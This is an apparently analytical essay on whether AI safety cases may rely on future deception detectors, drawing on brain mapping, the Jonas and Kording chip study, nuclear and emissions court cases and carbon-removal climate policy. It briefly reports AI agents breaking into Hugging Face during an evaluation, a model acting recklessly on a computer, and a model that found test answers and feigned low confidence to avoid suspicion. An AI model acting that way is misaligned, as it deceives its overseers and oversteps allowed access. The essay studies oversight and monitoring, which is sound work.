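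The 1986 wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans was not enough to predict how signals travel between its neurons, partly because it showed which neurons were connected but not how strongly, or whether a signal would excite or quieten the next neuron. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no direct connection with. The first broad test of the diagram came in 2023, when a team at Princeton used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. The team measured more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, which filled in some of the missing information. The signals often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because of the drifting chemicals.

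Mapping the fruit fly's brain has produced useful results sooner. In 2024 an international group published the wiring of an adult fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Another team turned it into a simple simulation, using the chemical each neuron releases to guess whether it excites or quietens the next neuron. When the team activated the simulated sugar-tasting neurons, the simulation identified neurons that real flies need to start feeding. A third group simulated the part of the brain that detects motion, and the simulation's predictions agreed with many earlier experiments.

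These successes show that dismissing wiring diagrams because of the worm would have been too pessimistic. But they concern circuits close to the senses, where researchers knew the inputs and could check the outputs on real flies. A hidden aim in an AI model is likely to be further from both the inputs and the outputs.

AI researchers already have much of the information that worm researchers lacked. A model's weights include the exact strength of every connection and whether it raises or lowers the next value, and a model has no drifting chemicals to account for. AI researchers therefore cannot learn from the worm's history whether complete information would be enough.

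### Six methods and one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017) tried to answer the question in their title, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, by studying a chip that people already understood. The chip, from the 1970s, ran the Atari games console and, in an almost identical version, the Apple I. Another team had dissolved its casing in acid, photographed its surface and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation could run real games and record the state of every transistor and wire.

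Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal, and analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience. They knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineering students learn how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with small circuits such as adders, keeping intermediate results in stores called registers. The table lists most of the analyses they tried.

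| Method | What it suggested | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | There are several types | There is only one physical type, wired in different ways |
| Disable transistors one at a time | 186 of them are needed for only one of the games | They do simple jobs, such as addition, that are not specific to any game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with brightness on the screen | Some respond strongly to particular levels of brightness | The five they examined have no direct connection with brightness |
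| Average the activity in each region | Regions have rhythms, as in a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Several regions influence each other | Some of these links are real, but the method missed others |
| Compress all the activity into six signals | Some match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | This is correct, but does not explain how the chip processes information |

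None of the methods recovered the engineers' explanation. Several produced results, such as a "Donkey Kong transistor", that would have looked like discoveries to someone who did not know the answer. Jonas and Kording noted that the results were surprisingly similar to those neuroscientists get from real brains.

In recent work on AI, Tigges and colleagues showed that short descriptions of the texts that most activate an artificial neuron predict very well when it will be active. Someone could write an equally good description of a transistor that responds to bright pixels and still be wrong about its function.

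The experiment has limits, which Jonas and Kording mostly acknowledge. A chip differs from a brain in many ways, although most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. They recorded only ten seconds of each game, while it was starting up, and never played one. They did not write simple programs for the chip, such as one that repeats the same addition, because neuroscientists cannot make a living brain do only one thing. They expected that disabling transistors would have been much more informative with such programs.

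Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip but deliberately studied it as if it were an animal. The study is good evidence that recording everything and applying standard methods is not enough. It is much weaker evidence against carefully designed experiments with the same access. Jonas and Kording blamed neuroscience's current approaches, not neuroscientists, and proposed testing new methods on chips, since anyone can check the result.

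### Are AI models easier to read than brains?

AI models are easier to study than brains in several ways. Developers have full access to their models, which gives them an advantage over neuroscientists as well as arms inspectors. The fMRI scanners that neuroscientists use measure blood flow in regions that each contain many neurons. Models also don't get tired, and a developer can change a single activation to see what happens. Outside auditors can do the same if the company lets them, which would address the prosecutors' complaint about Semrau's test.

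Interpretability researchers can also run the kind of experiment that Jonas and Kording did not. They can write prompts that require one small computation and trace that computation through the network, as they did when they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Such results are more like the fly's feeding circuit than the Donkey Kong transistor. But they may not lead to an explanation of the whole network, just as explaining some of the worm's reflexes did not lead to an explanation of the whole animal.

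The chip was easier to understand than a large AI model partly because people designed it. Its parts have names and purposes, so a researcher who knows that it contains adders can look for one. Nobody designed the internal parts of a language model, and researchers may not have a word for what they need to find. Models are also much larger than the chip, which has 3,510 transistors, and they vary more between versions than human brains do between people. Even among people, the judges in Semrau's case thought it mattered that he was 13 years older than anyone in the studies.

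The comparison with neuroscience is least favourable to interpretability in detecting lies, which is where safety plans need it most. Laken's method failed in court because nobody could check it on real lies. In his laboratory studies, though, the participants knew they were deceiving someone, and the researchers could find out who had taken the ring. Smith and colleagues found that AI researchers often cannot be sure whether a model is knowingly deceiving anyone.

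## When may a regulator count on technology that is not yet proven?

American courts have several times let a regulator count on technology that did not exist yet. They were most willing when someone could still correct a wrong forecast, and least willing when the regulator had not considered what would happen if the technology never came. The cases concerned nuclear reactors, nuclear waste and car exhausts. The clearest test, from a 1981 case about diesel cars, is fairly easy to pass, but a claim today that a reliable deception detector will exist by 2030 would probably fail it.

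### Building a reactor before the research is finished

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a nuclear power plant, later called Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The reactor was a fast breeder, a fairly new type that makes more fuel than it uses. The Atomic Energy Commission regulated reactors at the time, and its expert safety committee's report to it was noncommittal at best. The commission issued a construction permit anyway, on condition that the company show the final design to be safe before running the plant.

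Three trade unions objected that the commission had to be satisfied about safety before construction began. The commission admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible chance of releasing large amounts of radioactive material. It expected research to settle the question before the plant was due to start.

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's regulation required a weaker safety finding to allow a reactor's construction than to allow its operation. Before construction, the commission needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site, and that the company would supply the missing information. Before operation, it needed reasonable assurance that the finished design could run safely there.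 Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, thought this sensible because the field was changing so fast. "Problems which seem insuperable now may be solved to-morrow," he wrote, perhaps during construction itself.

Brennan relied heavily on the second finding. The company was building at its own risk, and the law barred the commission from considering how much money the company had spent. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each.

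Justice William Douglas, in dissent, did not believe that the second finding would be independent of the first. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry when Congress debated the law in 1954. Power companies had complained that they might instead build a plant and then be refused permission to run it, but Congress kept the two steps.

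Some evidence supports Douglas's view. A 1974 opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* quoted his warning, along with a study which found that the conversion of construction permits into operating licences "has been automatic". This could be because the commission was unable to refuse a finished plant, or because companies fixed the problems before they asked for a licence. The record of approvals alone isn't enough to tell which.

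### Did the open questions cause the accident at Fermi 1?

Fermi 1 received its operating licence in 1963. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising its power, parts of two fuel assemblies melted. A zirconium plate at the bottom of the reactor vessel had come loose and blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled the fuel. The reactor was well below full power, and no dangerous amount of radiation reached the public. Fermi 1 restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

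In 1956, the main technical worries had been an unexplained instability, which had partly melted a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho the year before, and the possibility that melted fuel might collect into a mass that could explode. Researchers later traced the instability to fuel rods that bent as they heated up. The designers of Fermi 1 allowed for this, and the instability played no part in the 1966 accident.

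The second worry did contribute to the accident, indirectly. Late in the project, designers had added zirconium plates as a precaution in case fuel ever melted through to the bottom of the vessel, and those plates caused the accident.

This makes Fermi 1 a poor example for either side. Finishing the research before construction would probably not have prevented a badly fixed plate. The stepwise increase in power that Brennan described may have limited the damage, since the blockage happened at low power. But the commission's second review, which was supposed to catch what the first could not, had approved the flawed design. Nobody had listed loose plates as an open question, and a regulator who checks only that every listed question has an answer will miss such a danger.

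### What the reactor rule asks for now

The regulation has become more demanding since 1961, when an applicant only had to explain what information was missing and roughly when it would be supplied. The current version, 10 CFR 50.35 (reproduced by FindLaw), requires the applicant to identify each safety feature that still needs research and have a programme "reasonably designed to resolve" the questions about it. The regulator must find reasonable assurance that those questions will be resolved by the latest date given for completing construction. A newer set of reactor rules repeats the requirement almost word for word, in the version CustomsMobile last checked in May 2026.

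A regulator can rely on a forecast when deciding whether a company may risk its own money on building a reactor. It then sets a hold point, so the company cannot run the reactor and expose the public to it until the evidence is finished. If the research fails, the company will have paid for a reactor it cannot run.

The reactor rule works because a reactor without fuel is harmless, but AI development has no stage that is so clearly safe. A trained model can act before release, while its developers are testing it or using it inside the company. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A developer that wants to copy the reactor rule would have to put the hold point before it gives the model tools, internet access or internal work, and perhaps before it finishes training.

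Douglas's worry about momentum also applies more strongly to AI. Waiting costs both reactor owners and AI developers money, but a developer's new model may also be out of date within months, so the pressure to accept weak evidence at the second step is probably greater.

### A repository that was always on its way

Nuclear reactors produce spent fuel that stays dangerous for longer than any human institution has lasted. Experts agree that it should eventually go into a permanent repository deep underground, but the United States has licensed reactors for decades without having one.

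In 1979 a federal appeals court told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider whether there was reasonable assurance that a solution for spent fuel would be ready by the time the plants' licences expired. If not, it had to consider whether the fuel could stay safely at the plants. The commission answered in 1984 with a set of findings known as the Waste Confidence Decision. These applied to every reactor, and nobody could challenge them when a particular plant applied for its licence.

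The commission then revised its forecast, as Judge David Sentelle (2012), in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, recounts.

| Year of the finding | When a repository would be available | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | 23–25 |
| 1990 | By 2025 | 35 |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | No date |

In the six years between the first two findings, the expected date moved back by 16 to 18 years. A delay of about three years for every year that passes is evidence that the forecaster does not understand its cause. The commission reviewed its findings in 1999 and changed nothing. By 2010 the government had given up on Yucca Mountain in Nevada after twenty years of work, and had no other site in view. The commission responded by removing the date, so its forecast could no longer be shown to be wrong. No repository had opened by the end of 2025.

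The obstacle was mostly political, because people near the proposed sites did not want the waste. The commission had found in 1984 that safe underground disposal was technically feasible, and few experts disputed it. A developer that forecasts a future tool can likewise be right about the science and still deliver the tool late because of money, staff or a change of strategy.

### Why the court struck the finding down

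Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 findings. Sentelle and his two colleagues shared the challengers' "considerable skepticism" that anybody would build a repository, but they did not decide the case on that ground. They did not say that the forecast was wrong, or even that the commission had to give a date.

They objected that the commission had never examined what would happen if the repository was never built. American environmental law requires an agency to consider both the probability of a harm and its consequences. It can skip the consequences only if the harm is so unlikely as to be "remote and speculative". The commission had found "reasonable assurance" of success, which Sentelle thought fell far short of finding that the chance of failure was negligible. An agency can be reasonably sure of something that has a 10% or 20%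 chance of going wrong.

The commission replied that it had already studied the environmental effects of nuclear fuel and found them insignificant. But that study assumed a repository existed, so it could not show what would happen without one. Sentelle wrote that the commission apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

A safety case can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer estimates a model's risk on the assumption that a deception detector will be working by next year, then cites the low estimate as evidence that a delay in building the detector would not matter much. Because the estimate assumes the detector will be ready on time, the developer can't use it to judge how much a delay would matter.

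The court also rejected the commission's findings about storing fuel at the plants in the meantime. The commission had extended the period it considered safe from 30 to 60 years after a plant's licence ended. Some storage pools had leaked, but it reasoned that the leaks had done little near-term harm to health. Sentelle answered that past leaks might have been harmless because of the particular sites "or even sheer luck", and that they showed little about another 30 years in ageing pools. The commission also cited recent improvements, which nobody had tested, and its own inspections. Sentelle dismissed the point about inspections as an argument that leaks would not happen because the commission was on duty.

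Anthropic's early risk reports rest partly on experience with earlier models. That is legitimate evidence, and the court allowed the commission to use past experience too. It faulted the commission for not asking whether the future would be different. That question is harder to avoid for AI models than it was for the pools, because the models become more capable with each version.

### What replaced it

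The commission stopped issuing final licences that depended on the finding until it had a replacement, which took two years. Its 2014 rule examined three cases instead of relying on a forecast: a repository opens within 60 years of the end of a plant's licence, opens a century after that, or never opens. The commission still thought the first was the most likely. For the third, it assumed people would guard the fuel indefinitely and replace its containers about every hundred years.

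States and environmental groups sued again, partly over that assumption, but this time they lost. The same appeals court (D.C. Circuit, 2016) held that the commission had not acted arbitrarily, while noting that the country still "lacks a permanent solution" for its spent fuel.

The 2012 ruling had a limited effect. The law behind it governs how agencies make decisions but does not require them to choose the safest option. Reactors went on producing waste, with no permanent place to put it. But the commission now had to describe what would happen if its preferred solution never arrived, and defend its licences on that basis too. It could do so because storage in steel and concrete works tolerably well. If an honest description had been alarming, the commission would have found it much harder to defend any licence.

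### The car that nobody could build yet

US regulation of car exhaust at first followed existing technology. From 1965, the federal government could only set limits that manufacturers already had the means to meet, and progress was slow. A cabinet secretary told Congress in 1967 that the state of the art "has tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the four largest car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

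In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress set emissions limits that no manufacturer knew how to meet. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than the 1970 limits allowed. Companies could apply for a single one-year delay if they could show that the technology was not available despite their best efforts.

Five companies applied in 1972, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused. It had data from about 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which a car had to go on meeting them. The EPA thought that the companies could succeed with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that uses a metal catalyst to turn pollutants into less harmful gases. It predicted the emissions of an old car from those of a nearly new one:

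emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The EPA then adjusted the results for the lead in petrol, for differences between prototypes and ordinary cars, and for replacing the converter halfway through the car's life. For Ford's cars it used a deterioration factor of about 0.8, which oddly implied that they would become cleaner with age. General Motors had not tested a car with the preferred type of converter, so the EPA took emissions from its cars without converters and estimated the effect of adding one, largely from tests on Fords.

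In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Harold Leventhal accepted that the EPA could count on technology still in development. He rejected the companies' argument that "available" meant available on the day they applied, because engineers could keep improving their designs while the factories prepared for production. But the EPA could not rely on a "crystal ball". The companies had produced test results that showed failure, and to overcome those results with a prediction, the EPA had to show that its method of prediction was reliable. It had not done so, and the court sent the decision back.

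In April 1973 the EPA granted the delay and set weaker limits in the meantime. Catalytic converters still arrived on schedule. In 1975, according to the White House, President Ford referred to pollution control devices "first used on 1975 cars". The full standard took longer. In June 1975 Ford asked Congress to keep the current limits from 1977 until 1981 (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). One reason, according to a White House paper (1975), was that the converter itself might be a health risk. Congress eventually required the 90% cut in hydrocarbons from the 1980 model year, five years late.

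The optimists were right that the device would work, but it took longer than they expected to do the whole job. The strict deadline probably helped by giving the manufacturers a reason to solve a problem that some of them had been accused of avoiding. Anthropic likewise defended its original promise to pause as an incentive to solve problems.

### The 1981 test

Diesel cars produced 30 to 70 times as much soot as petrol cars. In 1980 the EPA limited soot from new diesel cars to 0.60 grams a mile from 1982 and 0.20 grams from 1985. The worst diesel then on the market emitted 0.84 grams. Manufacturers could meet the 1982 limit with existing technology, but most would need new technology to meet the 1985 limit.

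The EPA's second limit counted on the trap-oxidizer, a filter that catches soot and periodically burns it off to prevent clogging. The longest any had lasted was 12,800 miles, about a quarter of the required distance, in a car that avoided hills, hard acceleration and speeds above 45 miles an hour. That filter caught about 55% of the soot. General Motors called it "totally impossible" to say when anyone would have a working system.

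Judge Abner Mikva (1981), in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U. S. Environmental Protection Agency*, upheld the limit. If courts demanded the certainty they expect about existing technology, he reasoned, the EPA could never set a limit until the technology had already arrived. Nobody has a scientific method for calculating when an unsolved design problem will be solved. He asked the EPA to do the following instead:

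1. Answer any theoretical objections to the technology.
2. Identify the major steps that remain.
3. Offer plausible reasons for believing that each step can be completed in the time available.

The EPA did not have to solve every engineering problem in advance, or rebut speculation that some unknown factor might get in the way.

The trap-oxidizer passed fairly comfortably. General Motors did not object to the idea in principle. Both sides agreed that the remaining work was to find a durable filter material, choose a way to burn the soot and build an automatic control to start the burning. The EPA argued that these were engineering problems that depended more on effort than on a scientific breakthrough. Researchers had made rapid progress in the previous 18 months, and had done few durability tests only because they had been working on more basic questions. General Motors had itself told the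 EPA that production for 1985 was possible.

That last piece of evidence was strong because it went against the company's interest. General Motors wanted a weaker limit, so it had an incentive to say the technology was far off.

Mikva also distinguished his case from Leventhal's. In 1973 the companies would soon have to commit to a design. In 1980 they had about five years, and the EPA could relax the limit in the meantime without much harm. Mikva accepted a less certain forecast partly because a mistake would be easier to correct.

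### What happened to the trap-oxidizer

The EPA's forecast that a trap oxidizer would be ready for the 1985 model year was half right. *The Regenerable Trap Oxidizer* (Abthoff, Schuster and colleagues, 1985) describes one that Mercedes-Benz fitted to two of its diesel models sold in California that model year.

The trap did not work as well as the EPA had hoped. *In-use performance of Daimler-Benz light-duty diesel particulate-trap oxidizers* reports tests on ten Mercedes diesel cars after 30,000 to 50,000 miles. Seven emitted less than 0.35 grams of soot a mile on the first test, and two more did so after the testers tried to burn their filters clean. Those nine cars met California's limit of 0.4 grams, but the federal limit was to be 0.2 grams. In June 1987 Mercedes recalled about 9,000 cars from 1985 to replace the device and announced that it would stop fitting it after the 1987 models,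 according to the Los Angeles Times' *9,000 Diesel Models Recalled by Mercedes* (1987). By then the EPA had delayed the federal limit by two years, to the 1987 model year. Self-cleaning filters did not become standard on diesel vehicles until the 2000s.

A forecast can therefore pass the 1981 test and still be wrong by about twenty years for most of the industry. The test screens out guesses but was never meant to show that a technology will arrive. A developer that passed it would have shown little more than that its forecast deserves serious consideration.

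### Would deception detection pass?

Suppose someone claims that by the end of 2030 a tool will detect at least 99% of leading AI models that practise strategic deception. That leaves four years to develop the tool, slightly less time than the EPA had.

Nanda's main theoretical objection to the claim is that failing to find deception proves little. Developers could answer it if they knew how often the tool misses deception. But Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the confirmed examples of deception they would need to measure this, and Nanda's objection stands until someone answers theirs.

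Smith and colleagues have described a known problem, tried several ways around it and explained why each falls short. Their objection is more specific than the speculation Mikva told the EPA it could ignore, which was General Motors' worry that unknown problems might appear once engineers had chosen a final design.

The second part of the test is easier because the major steps are reasonably clear, although researchers disagree about whether to work with neurons, features or plain-English explanations.

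| Step | Reason to expect it by 2030 | Is the reason plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect enough certain examples of strategic deception | Models now misbehave in real use more often, and sometimes write down their intentions | Only in part. Unwritten deception, the kind that matters most, is still hard to label |
| Build a detector that recognises them | Tools that put activations into words went from publication to use in Anthropic's monitors within seven months | Yes |
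| Show a miss rate below 1% | AI could help to build the 300 or so independent test models that this requires | Yes for planted flaws, but not yet for natural ones |
| Repeat the work for each new model | Much of it could be automated | Perhaps, if competitors leave enough time |
| Show that models have not learned to evade the detector | Developers can avoid training against it | Only in part, since a model might learn to evade it in other ways |

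The EPA could say that the remaining work on the trap-oxidizer was ordinary engineering. The same is true of the second step here, and possibly the fourth, but the first is a scientific problem and the third depends on the first. More money and faster AI researchers would surely help, but building detectors faster would still require a way to tell which ones work.

The industry's own forecasts are also weaker evidence than they were in 1980. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from predicting that the safeguard will be ready soon, whereas General Motors benefited from predicting the opposite. Nanda's doubts about his own field carry more weight because, like General Motors' admission, they go against the speaker's interest. Amodei bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035, so 2030 is the earliest year in a range from one of the field's most prominent optimists. Mikva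 approved the EPA's choice of 1985, even though the agency thought 1984 strongly likely, because the later date left a margin for error. The equivalent choice here would be 2035 or later.

On present evidence, the claim fails the first part of the test and some of the third. If researchers found a convincing way to establish what a model believes, the remaining work would look much more like engineering, and the claim might pass within a year or two of that discovery.

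A regulator could accept a more modest claim now. For example, a developer might predict that by 2030 tools that read activations will routinely raise useful alarms about deception, without saying how many cases they will miss. There is no serious theoretical objection to this, and Anthropic is already doing some of it. But that prediction would not support a safety case that depends on the tools finding no deception.

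Some shortfalls in a technology matter much more than others. Mikva noticed that the EPA would need to relax its limit only slightly if the filter turned out to be durable but caught only 55% of the soot. If the filter broke down after 12,000 miles, the limit would have to change completely for all but the smallest diesels. The detector in the earlier scan example needed a miss rate of 0.86% to bring the risk down to 0.1%. With a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, the risk would be about 0.12%, but with a miss rate of 5%, it would be almost 0.6%. A forecast may therefore still be usable if it is vague about false alarms, but it has to be precise about misses.

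### When the forecast is wrong

During the EPA's hearings in 1972, an official named George Allen compared the two mistakes the agency could make. If it kept the 1975 limits and nobody could meet them, it could relax them later. But if it granted a delay and the technology turned out to be ready, he said, the agency "probably can't correct" that mistake.

Leventhal thought the opposite. Relaxing the limits late would punish Ford, which was ahead of General Motors and would already have committed to cars that ran less well to be cleaner. Shutting down the industry was unthinkable because about one American job in seven depended on cars. But a year's delay would add little pollution, because the 1974 limits had already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% from uncontrolled levels. He concluded that the standard of proof "must take into account the nature and consequences of risk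 of error", and that in this case the consequences favoured the companies.

The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion when a developer wants to release a dangerous model based on a forecast. If the developer waits and the detector arrives early, it loses some revenue and the public goes without a useful product for a while. Releasing the model could do much greater harm, possibly permanent, if the detector never arrives. Under Leventhal's principle, the developer should have to prove more than the EPA did.

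In the car cases, the EPA also used its forecasts of new technology for a different purpose, which was to make a rule stricter. When a forecast failed, cars were dirtier than the EPA had planned but no dirtier than the previous limit allowed, and the agency could set a new date. People did breathe the extra soot, and some of the damage was permanent, but it built up slowly enough for the government to respond. A developer that takes advance credit uses its forecast to permit something that would otherwise be too risky. The waste finding did the same, and each year of licensed operation added fuel that somebody would have to look after whether or not the forecast came true.

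The EPA first set the 0.60 limit on diesel soot, which existing technology could meet, so nobody was exposed to uncontrolled exhaust while waiting for the filter. For AI releases that a developer can still reverse, this is a better example than the EPA's forecast about the filter. A developer could likewise rely on its existing safeguards if they justified the release without the detector, but then it would not need to count on the detector.

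## What are the costs of counting on a future tool, and of refusing to?

People who count on a future tool may work less on the alternatives while they wait, which can do harm even before the tool is late. Researchers have studied this effect most closely in climate policy, where it is obvious in computer models of the future but much harder to find in experiments with people. Refusing to count on the tool has drawbacks too. The alternatives may be no better, and holding a model back delays its benefits and may let a less careful developer take the lead.

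### Carbon removal in climate models

Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it. Researchers who advise governments use computer models to find the cheapest way to stay below a temperature limit, and in 2016 most of those models relied heavily on removal. *The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016) examined 76 scenarios with a likely chance of keeping warming below 2°C. These allowed the world to emit another 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 15 to 30 years' worth at the then-current rate. In many of them, people later removed a comparable amount.

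Most of the carbon removal was supposed to come from growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. The crops would have needed land one to two times the area of India, and only one large demonstration facility existed.

The models favoured removal because they gave less weight to future costs. Suppose removing a tonne will cost $200 in 2060. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that counts as only about $23 in 2016, so a model that minimises cost will put off any cut that would cost more than $23 in 2016. Modellers also often assumed perfect knowledge of future technology, which left out the chance that removal would fail.

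Anderson and Peters thought the chance that carbon removal would fail mattered most in deciding whether to delay emissions cuts. If removal worked as hoped, delay would lead to only a small, temporary overshoot. If it failed, temperatures could rise rapidly towards the 4°C of warming feared before the Paris Agreement. They supported research on removal technologies, but wanted governments to plan their cuts "on the premise that they will not work at scale".

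Ten years later, removal is still tiny compared with what the plans need. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the newer methods, which exclude forests and soils, remove about 2 million tonnes a year. Current scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C, which are not the ones Anderson and Peters studied, need 70 million tonnes a year by 2030 and 3.5 billion by 2050. Removal by the newer methods has been growing by 40% a year, which would bring it to about 11 million tonnes a year by 2030. Companies have recently built only about a fifth of the capacity they planned.

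Relying on future carbon dioxide removal also increases the amount that must be removed. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), delaying ambitious emissions cuts by ten years would mean removing at least another 150 billion tonnes. At today's rate, including removal by forests and soils, that would take almost 70 years.

### Did the promise delay the cuts?

Governments might have cut emissions slowly even without faith in carbon removal. Lackner (2016), in *The promise of negative emissions*, replied that Anderson and Peters had given no evidence that this faith had slowed the cuts. Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign site, describes an analogy from the same exchange. Supporters compared removal to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even if it may not save them. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal was like letting someone jump into a torrent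 because a rescue device might be invented later.

McLaren and Markusson make the best historical argument for a link in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020). They divide climate policy since about 1990 into five phases, each with its own kind of target and its own promised technologies. Britain planned a nuclear revival but completed only one more plant. Later, companies could justify new fossil-fuel power stations by calling them ready for carbon capture, although capture itself hardly got beyond research facilities. McLaren and Markusson argue that each technology started as a way to make the targets cheaper to meet and became unavoidable once other action was late. They don't think anyone necessarily intended the delay. But their mainly British examples can't show what governments would have done without the promises, since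 emissions cuts were also expensive and unpopular.

Experiments can isolate the effect of promising a future tool. Boldrini, Bosetti and Nunnari (2024), in *Negative Emission Technologies and Climate Cooperation*, had 600 students play a game in groups of five. Each group shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20 in a round. If the group took no more than 50, the pool refilled. If it took more, the game ended, unless the players could pay to restore the pool. Restoration cost the group either 25 or 75 units, and was available either always or half the time.

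Players gave up restraint only when restoration was both cheap and certain, which was sensible because taking 100 units and paying 25 leaves 75 a round, compared with 50 for restraint. In the other versions, they took about as much on average as players who had no way to restore the pool, although groups went over the limit more often when restoration was cheap but uncertain.

Surveys have given mixed results on whether reading about carbon removal lowers public support for cutting emissions. In a 2017 study of 984 US adults, Wolske and colleagues found that reading about some kinds of removal made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly lowered support for cutting emissions. Reading about replanting forests did not have this effect. Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, an overlapping team, mostly found no effect in two later experiments.

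None of these experiments tested the people who set climate policy. *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) concludes that researchers disagree largely because some study individuals and others study political and economic interests. *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay* (Markusson, Buck and colleagues, 2024) introduces several European case studies of such interests. In Denmark, for example, plans to store carbon in charcoal made from plant waste have helped industrial livestock farming continue as before. If the charcoal stores less carbon than expected, emissions will be higher than planned.

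The game suggests that the promise of a future technology is most dangerous when people underestimate its price and overestimate its odds of working. The students knew the exact price and odds of restoration, and mostly stayed careful when the odds were poor. Governments and companies hear about a future technology from people who want to sell it or use it as an excuse, so they may come to believe that it is cheap and certain when it is neither.

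### Does the same thing happen in AI?

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI developers. There is little public evidence that Anthropic, which has planned around interpretability for longest, neglected other safeguards because of it. Most of the ways the company listed to strengthen its 2025 pilot safety case were better monitoring, tests and checks. Bowman and Amodei also said openly that interpretability might fail or come too late, and the climate game suggests that people who hear this are less likely to relax.

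There is better evidence that interpretability has drawn researchers away from other work. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, reported that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of one training programme that June were about interpretability. Hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many people as those on other safety topics. These figures are old and describe people new to the field. Segerie was less confident that senior researchers were doing too much interpretability work.

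### Segerie's case

He mainly criticized the plan to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. He argued that a feature is not good or bad in itself. A neuron for deception may be active only because the model is reading a crime novel. Danger comes from how features combine and from what the model can do with the world outside it. When a model follows a recipe book, for example, part of its plan is in the book.

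A deceptive model may also have no deceptive thoughts to find. Segerie quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger, who compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot that has never planned for getting lost in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may never have planned to, but might still take the chance if it came.

Segerie thought that ordinary prompting, attacks on a model's safeguards and small models deliberately made deceptive would all teach researchers more about deception than interpretability would. He also worried that interpretability would give false comfort, because researchers could easily mistake a little understanding for a guarantee. Companies could use safety research to make building more powerful models look legitimate, and some of the findings might help to build those models.

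Newer results support part of this. Scott Alexander's overview of the field, *The Story So Far*, describes one from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. When the model took reckless actions on a computer, features for security risks and unsafe code were active. When researchers suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise risky actions and hold back. Removing the features because they looked alarming would have made the model more dangerous.

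But Segerie also wrote that interpretability had taught researchers nothing about deception so far, and that is no longer true. In another case Alexander describes, the same model came across the answers to a test. A tool that puts activations into words indicated that the model would report low confidence to avoid looking suspicious, and the model did give the correct answer with low confidence. As his main alternative to interpretability, Segerie hoped developers could keep models reasoning in readable English, which he expected to be much easier to monitor than activations. Written reasoning has since become less informative, so the case for doing without interpretability is weaker than it was in 2023.

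### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott object more narrowly to trying to explain a model from its smallest parts upwards. They compare a model to the weather, which nobody predicts by following each molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. An explanation that short would have to leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

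Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to more than a decade of disappointing results, including methods that seem to explain even random networks, a problem Méloux and colleagues reviewed. In another case, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in a large model called Chinchilla, but the explanation worked less well when they changed the task's format slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend spending less on the mechanistic approach and planning as if it will not work. Anderson and Peters made a similar recommendation about carbon removal.

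The argument about length is strongest against a plan to prove that a model has no dangerous aims, because such a proof can't leave anything out. It is weaker against tools that answer one question at a time. An engineer can find out why a model replied in Russian without explaining the rest of the model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want to look inside models, but they prefer to start with patterns across many neurons, a method Hendrycks helped develop. Several of the field's most useful results since their critique fit that advice, such as Anthropic's steering vector for test awareness and its monitors that put activations into words. Cammarata's work on readable neurons is the main evidence against it. The critique is therefore a problem for safety plans that rely on complete reverse-engineering, but may not be for plans that rely on better monitors.

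### Promises also raise money

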